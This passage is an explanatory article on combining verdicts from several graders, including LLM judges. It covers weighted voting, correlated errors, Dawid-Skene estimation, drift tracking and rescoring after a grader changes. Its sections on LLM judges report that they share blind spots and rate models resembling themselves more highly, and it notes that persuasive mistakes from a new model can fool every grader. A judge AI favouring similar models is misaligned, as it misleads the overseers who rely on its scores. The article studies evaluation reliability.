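On the old mix, three markers do slightly better than one. On the new mix, every added pair lowers the panel's specificity.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes a tension between the theorem's two premises, that voters err independently and that each is more likely to be right than wrong. Anything that affects several voters at once, such as misleading evidence, makes their errors correlated. Independence becomes plausible only among cases where these shared influences are the same, but in some of those groups of cases most voters will be wrong. Even an enormous jury can then be right only about as often as the evidence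 points to the correct answer.

### Weighting the votes

Graders with different accuracies shouldn't all have the same vote. Suppose that an answer is equally likely to be correct or wrong before any grader sees it. By Bayes' rule, a pass from a grader with accuracy $p$ multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by $p/(1-p)$, and a fail divides the odds by the same amount. If the errors are independent, these factors multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

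$$\ln\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})} = \sum_{\text{passes}} w_i - \sum_{\text{fails}} w_i, \qquad w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

The panel should pass the answer if the sum is positive. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) and *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) showed that this rule is optimal for independent voters. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) derives the same weights by pairing each pattern of right and wrong votes with its opposite. For example, a rule that sides with A against B and C is right if only A is right and wrong if only A is wrong, so it should side with A only if A is more likely to be the only one right than the only one wrong.

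Shapley and Grofman give the example of five people with accuracies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Either of the best two alone is right 90% of the time and a simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, but a weighted vote reaches 92.7%. The best two decide the weighted vote when they agree, and the majority of the other three decides it when they don't.

A grader's sensitivity usually differs from its specificity, so its passes and fails need separate weights. For the answer-marker, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, a pass adds ln(0.9/0.3) = 1.10 to the log-odds that the answer is correct, and a fail subtracts ln(0.7/0.1) = 1.95. The base rate also matters, because the sum starts from its log-odds. If only 10% of answers are correct, two passes from independent markers with these rates raise the odds from 1/9 to 1/9 × 3 × 3 = 1, so the answer is only 50% likely to be correct.

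### Weights that have gone out of date

The best weights depend on accuracies that an owner measured on old cases. Take three independent graders with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. Their weights are 2.20, 0.85 and 0.41, so the first grader outweighs the other two together, and the panel is right 90% of the time. If the first grader's accuracy then falls to 0.7 and the owner keeps the old weights, the panel still follows that grader and scores 0.70. Fresh weights would be 0.85, 0.85 and 0.41, which amounts to a simple majority, and the panel would score

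$$0.294 + 0.196 + 0.126 + 0.126 = 0.742.$$

The terms are the probabilities that all three graders are right, that only the third is wrong, that only the second is wrong, and that only the first is wrong.

Smaller changes in accuracy may not require new weights. The first grader's verdict should still decide the panel's as long as that grader's accuracy is above about 78%. If it fell from 90% to 80%, the old weights would still give the best decisions, although the panel would be less accurate.

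Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights*, prove that if the estimated accuracies are neither too high nor too low on average, the panel's real accuracy equals, on average, the accuracy its owner calculates from them. The loss from not knowing the exact weights is also small. But drift can push the estimates in one direction, as in the example, where the owner expects 90% and gets 70%. Bai and colleagues also find that overestimating a source usually does more harm than underestimating it, which is a reason to give less weight to a grader that may have deteriorated.

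### Nine judges with the same blind spots

All of these gains require the graders' errors to be independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how far language-model judges meet that condition. The panel had nine judges from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the main task, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The true label was the most common answer among 100 people.

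To measure dependence, Kohli calculated the correlation $\phi$ between each two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both judges are wrong on exactly the same cases. A formula from survey sampling converts the average correlation into an effective number of votes among $k$ judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2.$$

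With the same average correlation, no number of extra judges would raise this above 1/0.391 ≈ 2.6. The formula describes the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide to the accuracy of a majority vote. Kohli therefore also simulated how accurate the panel would have been if each judge had kept its own error rates but erred independently:

| Task | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Majority if errors were independent |
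|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better answer (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the first task, all nine judges were wrong about the same 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such pairs would have been less than one. Even when the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time.

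Some of these shared errors may be disagreements with the crowd about what the labels mean. The judges labeled too many pairs as contradictions, which accounts for about half of the wrong labels on the pairs that all nine missed. But such disagreements can't fully explain the shared errors, because RewardBench has fixed correct answers and the average correlation there was higher, at 0.44.

Using models from different companies did not help much. Judges from the same company had an average error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for judges from different companies. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies, and the highest correlation was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60). Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69%.

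Kim and colleagues compared 349 models from a Hugging Face leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. This agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and about 8 points higher for models with the same basic architecture. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection.

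Random choice is a weak baseline for agreement on wrong answers, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Mistakes in the answer key would also look like shared errors, because good models would all give the right answer and be marked wrong. A pass-or-fail grader can give only one wrong verdict on each case, so two graders that are both wrong must agree. The important measure is therefore how often they are wrong on the same cases, which Kohli's correlations capture directly.

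If some graders are known to err together, the owner can count them as one. Shapley and Grofman suggest dividing voters into blocs, finding the best rule within each bloc and weighting the bloc by its accuracy. Suppose five graders are each right 80% of the time, but three of them always give the same verdict. Those three always form the majority, so the panel is right only 80% of the time. Counting them as a single vote leaves three independent votes and raises accuracy to 89.6%. Kohli's results suggest that grouping graders by company is a poor way to find such blocs, so the owner would have to find them from errors on labelled cases.

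### How a shift can make errors more alike

Correlations measured on old cases may not hold on new ones either. Suppose nine graders are all wrong on the same 10% of cases. On the rest, each is independently right eight times out of nine, so each is right 80% of the time overall. The correlation between any two graders' errors is 0.44, the same as on RewardBench, and the majority is right about 90% of the time.

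A new model then starts writing the answers, and the share of cases in the blind spot rises to 30%. The graders haven't changed, but each one's accuracy falls to 62% and the majority's to 70%. The error correlation rises to 0.71, and the effective number of votes falls from 2.0 to 1.4. A shift away from the blind spot would make the graders' errors less alike.

Replacing every judge on a panel with a better one may also reduce the benefit of voting. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for the agreement that accuracy alone produces.

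The same paper found that judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, however, Llama was more accurate, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. The preference remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. If a panel's judges are similar, they may all overrate the same new model.

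### Asking one grader several times

Repeated verdicts from one grader differ only because its output is partly random. Averaging them removes that randomness, but not the mistakes the grader makes every time.

Suppose a grader is right 95% of the time on four-fifths of cases and 20% of the time on the rest, so its overall accuracy is 80%. The majority verdict of five runs is right on 99.9% of the easier cases but 5.8% of the harder ones, which raises overall accuracy to only 81%. A majority vote of five independent graders, each 80% accurate, would be right 94% of the time.

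Yang and colleagues sampled the smallest Qwen3 judge repeatedly on LLMBar's deliberately misleading comparisons. It was right on 46.3% of them with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The error correlation between repeated votes was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and about 0.7 for the MiniMax judges. Repetition helps most when a judge wavers on cases it usually gets right.

### Estimating errors from agreement

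Weighted voting requires knowing each grader's accuracy, and measuring that normally requires true labels. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates the error rates and the true labels together, using only the graders' verdicts. It alternates between estimating the error rates from the current guesses about the labels and updating those guesses using the error rates.

Suppose graders A, B and C have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, which their owner doesn't know, and make independent errors on 1,000 answers. To keep the arithmetic simple, half the answers are correct and each grader is equally accurate on correct and wrong ones. (The full method estimates the base rate and each grader's sensitivity and specificity separately.) The second column of the table shows how often each pattern of verdicts would occur:

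| Verdicts | Answers | Chance that the majority is right, after one round |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 440 | 99% |
| A disagrees with B and C | 120 | 66% |
| B disagrees with A and C | 140 | 74% |
| C disagrees with A and B | 300 | 95% |

The owner begins by treating the majority verdict as the true label. A agrees with the majority on 880 answers, B on 860 and C on 700, so the first estimates of their accuracies are 0.88, 0.86 and 0.70.

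The owner then uses these estimates to work out how likely the majority is to be right in each row. When A disagrees with B and C, the odds in favour of the majority are

$$\frac{0.86}{0.14} \times \frac{0.70}{0.30} \div \frac{0.88}{0.12} \approx 1.95,$$

which is a probability of 66%. This completes one round.

The next round recalculates the accuracies, but now counts A as right on 34% of the 120 answers where it disagreed with both B and C. The new estimates are 0.86 for A, 0.84 for B and 0.63 for C. After many more rounds, they settle at the true values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. At these values A outweighs B and C together, so the method follows A even when B and C both disagree with it. It is then right on 90% of the answers, compared with 87.6% for a simple majority, and it needs no labelled answers.

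Now suppose that 300 of the next 1,000 answers contain a new kind of persuasive mistake. B and C pass all 300 and are right about the other 700, while A is still right about 90% of both groups. A disagrees with the other two on 270 + 70 = 340 answers. The method starts from the majority verdict, so it estimates that B and C are always right and A is right 66% of the time. Because B and C always agree, these estimates never change. The method's verdicts are right on 70% of the answers, whereas A alone would have been right on 90%. Adding more unlabelled answers of the same kind would make the estimates more precise without correcting them.

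When Kohli tried the method on the nine judges, it did slightly worse than a simple majority vote on the first set of sentence pairs (70.7% against 72.0%) and slightly better on AlphaNLI (89.5% against 88.7%). On the other two tasks, it made almost no difference.

Kohli also weighted each judge's vote by its accuracy on labelled cases. This gained at most 0.2 percentage points, and Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can overcome the correlation. That conclusion is too strong. The judges' accuracies on the first task ranged only from 64% to 72%, and Kohli used these as the weights instead of their log-odds. With weights this similar, the four best judges can never outvote the other five, so the weighting could only break ties.

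Giving all the weight to the best judge would have raised accuracy on SNLI from 77.7% to 84.2%, nearly half of the way to the accuracy predicted for independent judges. But identifying that judge requires true labels, and Norman and colleagues' results suggest that the best judge on one set of cases may not be the best on the next.

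## Combining verdicts over time

If the most accurate grader changes from one set of cases to the next, a panel's owner has to keep re-estimating each grader's accuracy and decide how much weight to give older evidence. Using a series of results, such as monthly pass rates, to tell whether the answers have changed is a separate task. It depends on those accuracy estimates, because a pass rate is hard to interpret without the graders' error rates for the same month.

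### How much old audits should count

An audit compares one verdict with its true label. Suppose 180 of 200 audited verdicts were right last quarter, but only 12 of 20 this week. Pooling all the audits gives an accuracy of 192/220 = 0.87, which is a sensible estimate if accuracy has not changed. Using this week alone gives 0.60, and assumes that last quarter is no guide at all. A compromise is to count each old audit as a tenth of a new one:

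$$\frac{0.1 \times 180 + 12}{0.1 \times 200 + 20} = \frac{30}{40} = 0.75.$$

On this record, it is hard to believe that nothing has changed. A grader that is right 90% of the time would get 12 or fewer right out of 20 about once in 2,400 weeks. But the owner needs a rule for ordinary weeks too, when the evidence is less clear. The table shows each rule's typical error (the root mean square) in percentage points, if accuracy was 90% last quarter:

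| True accuracy this week | Pool everything | This week alone | Old audits at a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| 80% | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| 60% | 27 | 11 | 16 |

Pooling all verdicts gives an estimate with little noise, but the estimate responds slowly to a change. Using only a short window of recent verdicts gives a faster but noisier response. Discounting older verdicts falls between the two and does best after a moderate change.

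An owner can also discount older audits every week by multiplying all earlier counts by a fixed factor before adding the new ones. With 20 audits a week and a factor of 0.9, the estimate is as steady as a plain average of 380 audits, but it takes seven weeks to reflect half of a sudden change. With a factor of 0.5, the estimate reflects half of the change within a week but is only as steady as a plain average of 60 audits.

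Discounting older verdicts assumes that the next verdict will resemble the latest ones, which isn't always true. *Predicting Next Label Quality* (Jung, Park and Lease, 2014) gives the example of two workers who each label ten items and get five right. Alice alternates between right and wrong, while Bob starts badly and gets the last four right. Pooling gives both 50%. Giving each answer half the weight of the one after it gives Bob 95% and Alice 33%. That seems reasonable for Bob, but Alice's last answer was wrong, so her next will be right if her pattern continues.

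### A two-state filter

A filter replaces the fixed discount with an explicit model of change. Suppose a grader is either sound, and right 90% of the time, or degraded, and right 60% of the time. Between one audit and the next, there is a 2% chance that it switches from its current state to the other. If $q$ is the probability before an audit that the grader is sound, Bayes' rule gives the probability afterwards:

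$$p = \frac{0.9\,q}{0.9\,q + 0.6\,(1-q)} \;\text{ after a hit}, \qquad p = \frac{0.1\,q}{0.1\,q + 0.4\,(1-q)} \;\text{ after a miss}.$$

A hit here is a right verdict and a miss is a wrong one. Adjusting $p$ for the 2% chance of a switch then gives the starting probability for the next audit, $q = 0.98\,p + 0.02\,(1-p)$.

After a long run of hits, $q$ levels off at 0.94, because the grader might always have just switched. From there, a short run of audits might look like this:

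| Audit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Hit | Miss | Miss | Hit | Miss | Hit | Hit | Hit |
| Probability that the grader is sound | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

Each miss cuts the odds that the grader is sound to a quarter, while each hit multiplies them by only 1.5, so it takes three or four hits to make up for one miss.

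The 2% chance of switching limits how much old evidence counts. Without it, if a grader degraded after 1,000 audits in which it was sound, the filter would need about 730 more audits to bring the odds back to even. Models that treat reliability as a fixed trait have this problem. With the 2% chance, about ten audits are usually enough.

This week's 12 hits and 8 misses would lower the probability that the grader is sound from 0.94 to about 0.03, if we ignore switches during the week. The estimated accuracy is then 0.61, much lower than the 0.75 from discounting, because the model allows only two levels of accuracy and the week's results fit the lower one exactly. The estimate depends on that assumption. A grader whose accuracy had settled at 80% would fit neither level, and the filter's estimate would keep moving between them. A sound grader will also sometimes miss twice in a row, which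 is enough to lower the probability to about one half.

*Optimal Testing for Crowd Workers* (Bragg, Mausam and Weld, 2016) used a similar model to decide when to test people doing paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In the model, a worker is either skilful or unskilful and starts out diligent, but may lapse into guessing at random. The system uses test questions with known answers to update its estimate of the worker's skill and diligence, then chooses whether to test the worker again, assign real work or hire a replacement. Employers typically use a fixed 10% to 30% of questions as tests. The adaptive policy scored up to 111% higher than common fixed policies on a measure that rewarded right answers and deducted points for wrong ones and for each question asked.

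A grader's owner could likewise audit more often when the filter's estimate is uncertain. But Bragg and colleagues' model assumes that workers never recover from a lapse. That assumption fits bored workers better than software, because a provider can reverse a bad update.

### Annotators whose accuracy changes

Much of the work on changing reliability concerns people who label data. *A Streaming Algorithm for Crowdsourced Data Classification* (2016) lists four reasons why their error rates may change: the type of data changes, people learn with practice, their knowledge goes out of date, or new people replace old ones. A language model with fixed weights doesn't improve with practice, but the other three reasons have close equivalents for AI graders.

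The evidence on how much workers' accuracy changes over time is mixed. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) followed workers who had completed over 100 tasks and found that their accuracy, measured against the majority's answers, changed very little between their first task and their last. But in *A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms* (2024), some workers' accuracy on a single set of tasks differed from their overall accuracy by more than 0.5. For two workers with over 50,000 labels each, accuracy on one set was moderately correlated (above 0.3) with accuracy on the next few. Correlation of this kind makes recent audits more informative than old ones.

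These findings are compatible, because a worker can have good and bad days without any long-term trend. Accuracy on a set of only a few tasks also varies a lot by chance, but chance alone wouldn't produce a correlation between neighbouring sets.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) looked for changes in accuracy within single sessions of an image-labelling study. Participants averaged 94.9% accuracy, but 18 of them dropped by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of the session. Some participants who failed attention checks performed close to random guessing for most of the session, which the paper sensibly treats as a lack of effort, not drift.

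*A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy* (Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider, 2010) tracks accuracy with a particle filter, which maintains many weighted guesses instead of two states. Suppose three guesses for one annotator's accuracy, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, have equal weight, and the annotator then gives a wrong label. The guesses assign that error probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, so their weights become 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and the average falls from 0.77 to 0.70. Before the next label, the filter moves each guess by a small random amount because the annotator's accuracy may have changed. The method also uses the estimates to choose which annotators to ask next.

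Donmez and colleagues report that the method tracks annotators' accuracy well even without true labels. In that case it has to infer the right answers from the annotators, so mistakes that most of them share would probably distort its estimates, as they do in Dawid and Skene's method. *Dynamic Bayesian Combination of Multiple Imperfect Classifiers* (2012) presents another method that combines sources while tracking each one's reliability over time.

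Jung and colleagues object that Donmez and colleagues tested their method only in simulation, and that real workers don't follow its assumption of purely random movement. In their own model, a hidden quantity $x_t$ determines the probability of a right answer:

$$x_t = c + \varphi\,x_{t-1} + \text{noise}, \qquad P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x_t}}.$$

A positive $\varphi$ makes good and bad periods persist, and a negative one produces a worker like Alice. With $c = 0.1$ and $\varphi = 0.9$, a worker who starts at 27% accuracy will tend towards 73%, whereas under purely random movement they would not. Jung and colleagues fitted the model to 63 people who had judged the relevance of web pages. It was better at predicting whether their next labels would be right than each person's running accuracy, which is the same as pooling.

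### Fixed share

All of these filters need a model of how accuracy changes. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, give a rule for combining several graders that comes with a guarantee even if no such model is right. Each of $n$ graders has a weight $w_i$ and states a probability that the answer is correct, and the panel uses the weighted average of these probabilities. When the true label arrives, let $p_i$ be the probability that grader $i$ gave to it. The weights then change in two steps:

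$$v_i = \frac{w_i\,p_i}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j}, \qquad w_i^{\text{next}} = (1-\alpha)\,v_i + \frac{\alpha}{n}.$$

The first step is Bayes' rule. In the second, every grader gives up a fixed share $\alpha$ of its weight, and the rule divides the total equally among all of them. (The original version differs slightly, in that a grader gets back none of what it gave up.)

Suppose graders A and B always state 90% confidence in their verdicts, and $\alpha$ is 0.02. After a long run of cases on which A is right and B is wrong, B's weight settles at about 1%. If B then starts being right and A wrong, B's weight rises to 10% after one case, 50% after two and 89% after three. Without the sharing step, B would need as many successes to match A's weight as it had failures before.

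The guarantee concerns the panel's loss, which on each case is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true label. The comparison is with someone who knows all the labels in advance and picks the best grader for each stretch of cases. If that person changes grader $k$ times over $T$ cases, the panel's extra loss is at most

$$(k+1)\ln n + k \ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + (T-1-k)\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}.$$

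This version of the bound comes from *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (Koolen and van Erven, 2010). For five graders, 1,000 cases, two changes and $\alpha = 0.002$, the bound is about 19. A calibrated grader that is always 90% confident has a loss of about 325 over 1,000 cases, so not knowing when to switch adds at most 6% to that loss. With $\alpha = 0.02$, the bound is 33, which suggests that the choice of $\alpha$ matters but needn't be exact.

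Koolen and van Erven write the rule as a filter whose hidden state is the grader to follow. The two-state filter does the same calculation, with "sound" and "degraded" in place of the two graders and an $\alpha$ of 0.04, half of which returns to the state it came from. But the guarantee holds for any sequence of cases, including one that an opponent designed.

The rule has two limits in practice. It learns only from cases with true labels. The panel also does nearly as well as the best available grader in each period, so the panel can still do badly if a new model's persuasive mistakes fool every grader.

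Koolen and van Erven also consider sources that keep learning, such as a grader whose owner recalibrates it after every audit. They built a version of the rule that restarts the learning at each possible switch, with a guarantee of the same form. On artificial data in which the pattern changed every 100 cases, sources that learned only from cases since the last change did far better than those that learned from all past cases. If the data have not changed, however, restarting discards useful labels.

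### Reading a series of pass rates

A steady pass rate is easy to mistake for steady quality. Suppose the answer-marker's sensitivity stays at 0.9, but its specificity slips from 0.7 to 0.5 over five months as wrong answers become more persuasive. If the share of correct answers falls at the same time, the pass rate may not move at all:

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
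| Specificity | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Answers that are correct | 50% | 45% | 40% | 33% | 25% |

The marker wrongly passes 15% of all answers in the first month and 37.5% in the fifth. Over the same period, correct passes fall from 45% of all answers to 22.5%, so the overall pass rate is 60% in both months.

Correcting the pass rate with the first month's error rates gives 50% every month, which would make the owner more confident in the mistake. The Rogan-Gladen correction needs the error rates of the month being estimated. For month 5, it gives (0.60 + 0.50 − 1) / 0.4 = 25%. If the owner pooled equal numbers of labelled wrong answers from all five months, the average specificity would be 0.60 and the estimate for month 5 would be 40%. The choice between pooling and discounting therefore affects the estimated quality of both the answers and the grader.

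Correcting each month separately is noisy. If the owner labels 200 random answers in month 5, the corrected estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 16 percentage points, because the marker's Youden's J has fallen to 0.4. Estimating the share of correct answers from the 200 labels alone gives a margin of 6 points. Tuned prediction-powered inference, which combines the labels with the marker's verdicts, only reduces this to 5.6 points, so the marker adds almost nothing by this stage.

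Random audits also don't require the graders' errors to stay the same. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* tested its method with judges that were all biased in one direction, judges whose errors had a correlation of 0.82, and judges that all failed on the same 8% of cases. The estimates remained valid in every test because the cases for human review were selected at random. Worse judges only make such estimates less precise. A monthly series needs new audits each month, since the previous month's human labels don't cover the new answers.

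An average over all cases can also hide a change in one group. Li simulated a mild drop in quality on only one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the drop, even when a strong judge checked 30% of the items, but a monitor that tracked each topic separately detected it with the same amount of checking.

### Linking results when the grader changes

When a grader is replaced, the new scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. Yang and colleagues call this problem evaluator-replacement ambiguity, meaning that a new score could reflect the new grader's ability, its biases or the way software parses its replies. The usual remedy is to have the old and new graders mark the same answers.

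When half of the answers were correct, switching to the better marker (sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.9) lowered the pass rate from 60% to 52.5%. The gap between the markers depends on the base rate, so adding 7.5 points to every later result would not reliably correct for the switch. If 80% of answers are correct, both markers pass 78%, and the adjustment would add a false rise of 7.5 points.

As long as both error profiles are stable, the two pass rates lie on a straight line:

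$$\text{old pass rate} = 0.23 + 0.71 \times \text{new pass rate}.$$

The owner can find this line without true labels by having both markers grade two sets with different shares of correct answers, such as easy and hard questions. The result shows only how many answers the old marker would have passed, not how many are correct.

Examination boards have long used overlaps, which they call trend scoring. When a written-answer question appears in a second year, examiners or a scoring program regrade some of the first year's answers. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, warn that the choice of answers to regrade can create apparent drift or hide a real change.

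For example, suppose a grader passes 80% of answers but is somewhat inconsistent. On a second marking, it passes 90% of the answers it had passed before and 40% of those it had failed. A stricter replacement passes 75% and 25% of the same two groups. The table shows the pass rate before and after regrading 100 answers:

| Second grader | 80 old passes and 20 old fails | 50 old passes and 50 old fails |
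|---|---|---|
| The same grader | 80% → 80% | 50% → 65% |
| Stricter replacement | 80% → 65% | 50% → 50% |

The balanced sample makes the unchanged grader look more lenient and the stricter one look unchanged. This happens because the sample contains too many old fails, many of which were bad luck and become passes when marked again.

Donoghue and Sgammato recommend looking at each original score separately. The owner would compare how many old passes pass again under the new grader (75% here) with how many passed again when the old grader marked them twice (90%), and do the same for old fails. In their simulations, this method worked and the usual comparison of averages didn't. Another option, used in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022), is to reweight the regraded sample to match the original mix of scores.

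### What to do with past verdicts

Once an owner discovers that a grader has drifted, some of its past verdicts are in doubt. It is hard to tell which ones, because drift begins before anyone detects it. For example, a CUSUM chart that needs 53 labelled harmful texts to detect a fall in sensitivity from 0.9 to 0.8 will take about 53,000 texts to do so if 1% of texts are harmful and the owner labels a random tenth of all texts. By then, the classifier will have missed about 53 more harmful texts than it would have without the drift.

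Later audits help show when the grader changed. After the second of the eight audits above, the two-state filter put the probability that the grader was sound at 0.80. Given all eight results, the probability that it was sound at that point is 0.55, because the later misses make an early change more likely.

The owner can then keep the doubtful verdicts, discount them or regrade the cases. Keeping them is reasonable if the change was too small to affect any decision. Discounting means weighting each verdict by how accurate the marker was when it gave it. A pass multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by 3 when the marker's specificity was 0.7, but by only 1.8 after it fell to 0.5. Discounting improves totals and averages, but it doesn't identify which passes were wrong.

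Regrading old cases can correct earlier verdicts, provided that the cases still exist and the new grader is better. It also puts old and new results on the same scale, which can matter a great deal. The Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores text for toxicity, and researchers have used it to compare language models. Jigsaw retrained it from time to time, often without telling users. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) rescored a well-known set of about 100,000 prompts in February 2023 and compared the results with the scores from 2020. The number of prompts scored as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a 46% drop (the paper's text gives 49%).

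They also rescored the outputs of 37 models on the HELM leaderboard, which was only about six months old. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd. The newer version of the toxicity classifier gave lower scores, so new models scored with it had an unfair advantage over older models that kept their original scores.

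Pozzobon and colleagues advise leaderboards to rescore a fixed control set whenever they add a model. If the control set's scores have changed, the leaderboard should rescore every earlier model and remove any it can't rescore or mark them as outdated. This makes the results comparable, but their experiment doesn't show that the newer scores were more accurate.

Regrading may also become impossible. Perspective closes at the end of 2026, and Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, point out that nobody will then be able to recover or verify its scores. They have published scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers could score the same texts with a successor and compare the results, but the archive can't reproduce the scores that earlier versions of Perspective would have given.

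How much comparability matters depends on the use. Someone who wants to know whether models have become less toxic since 2020 should score all of them with the same version of the grader, even if there is a more accurate grader that can't be run on the old outputs. The trend will still be wrong if that version's error rates differ between old and new models, so a sample from each period still needs true labels. For a decision about a single case, such as a student's mark or a blocked account, consistency with past mistakes has little value, and the owner should regrade with the most accurate method available.

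Owners should also keep the old verdicts, along with each original answer, the grader's raw reply, the grader's version and the date. Someone can then regrade the answers later, or check whether a change came from the grader or from the software that read its replies. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, pairs of judges debated their verdicts, and accuracy rose by as much as 32 percentage points. The program had counted unreadable first replies as votes for answer A and had not saved them, so Yang and colleagues could not tell how much of the gain came from the debate. Examination boards sometimes find a change in scoring between years that linking cannot correct. Donoghue and Sgammato note that a board may then treat the same question as a different question in each year, or leave it out of the second year's results.
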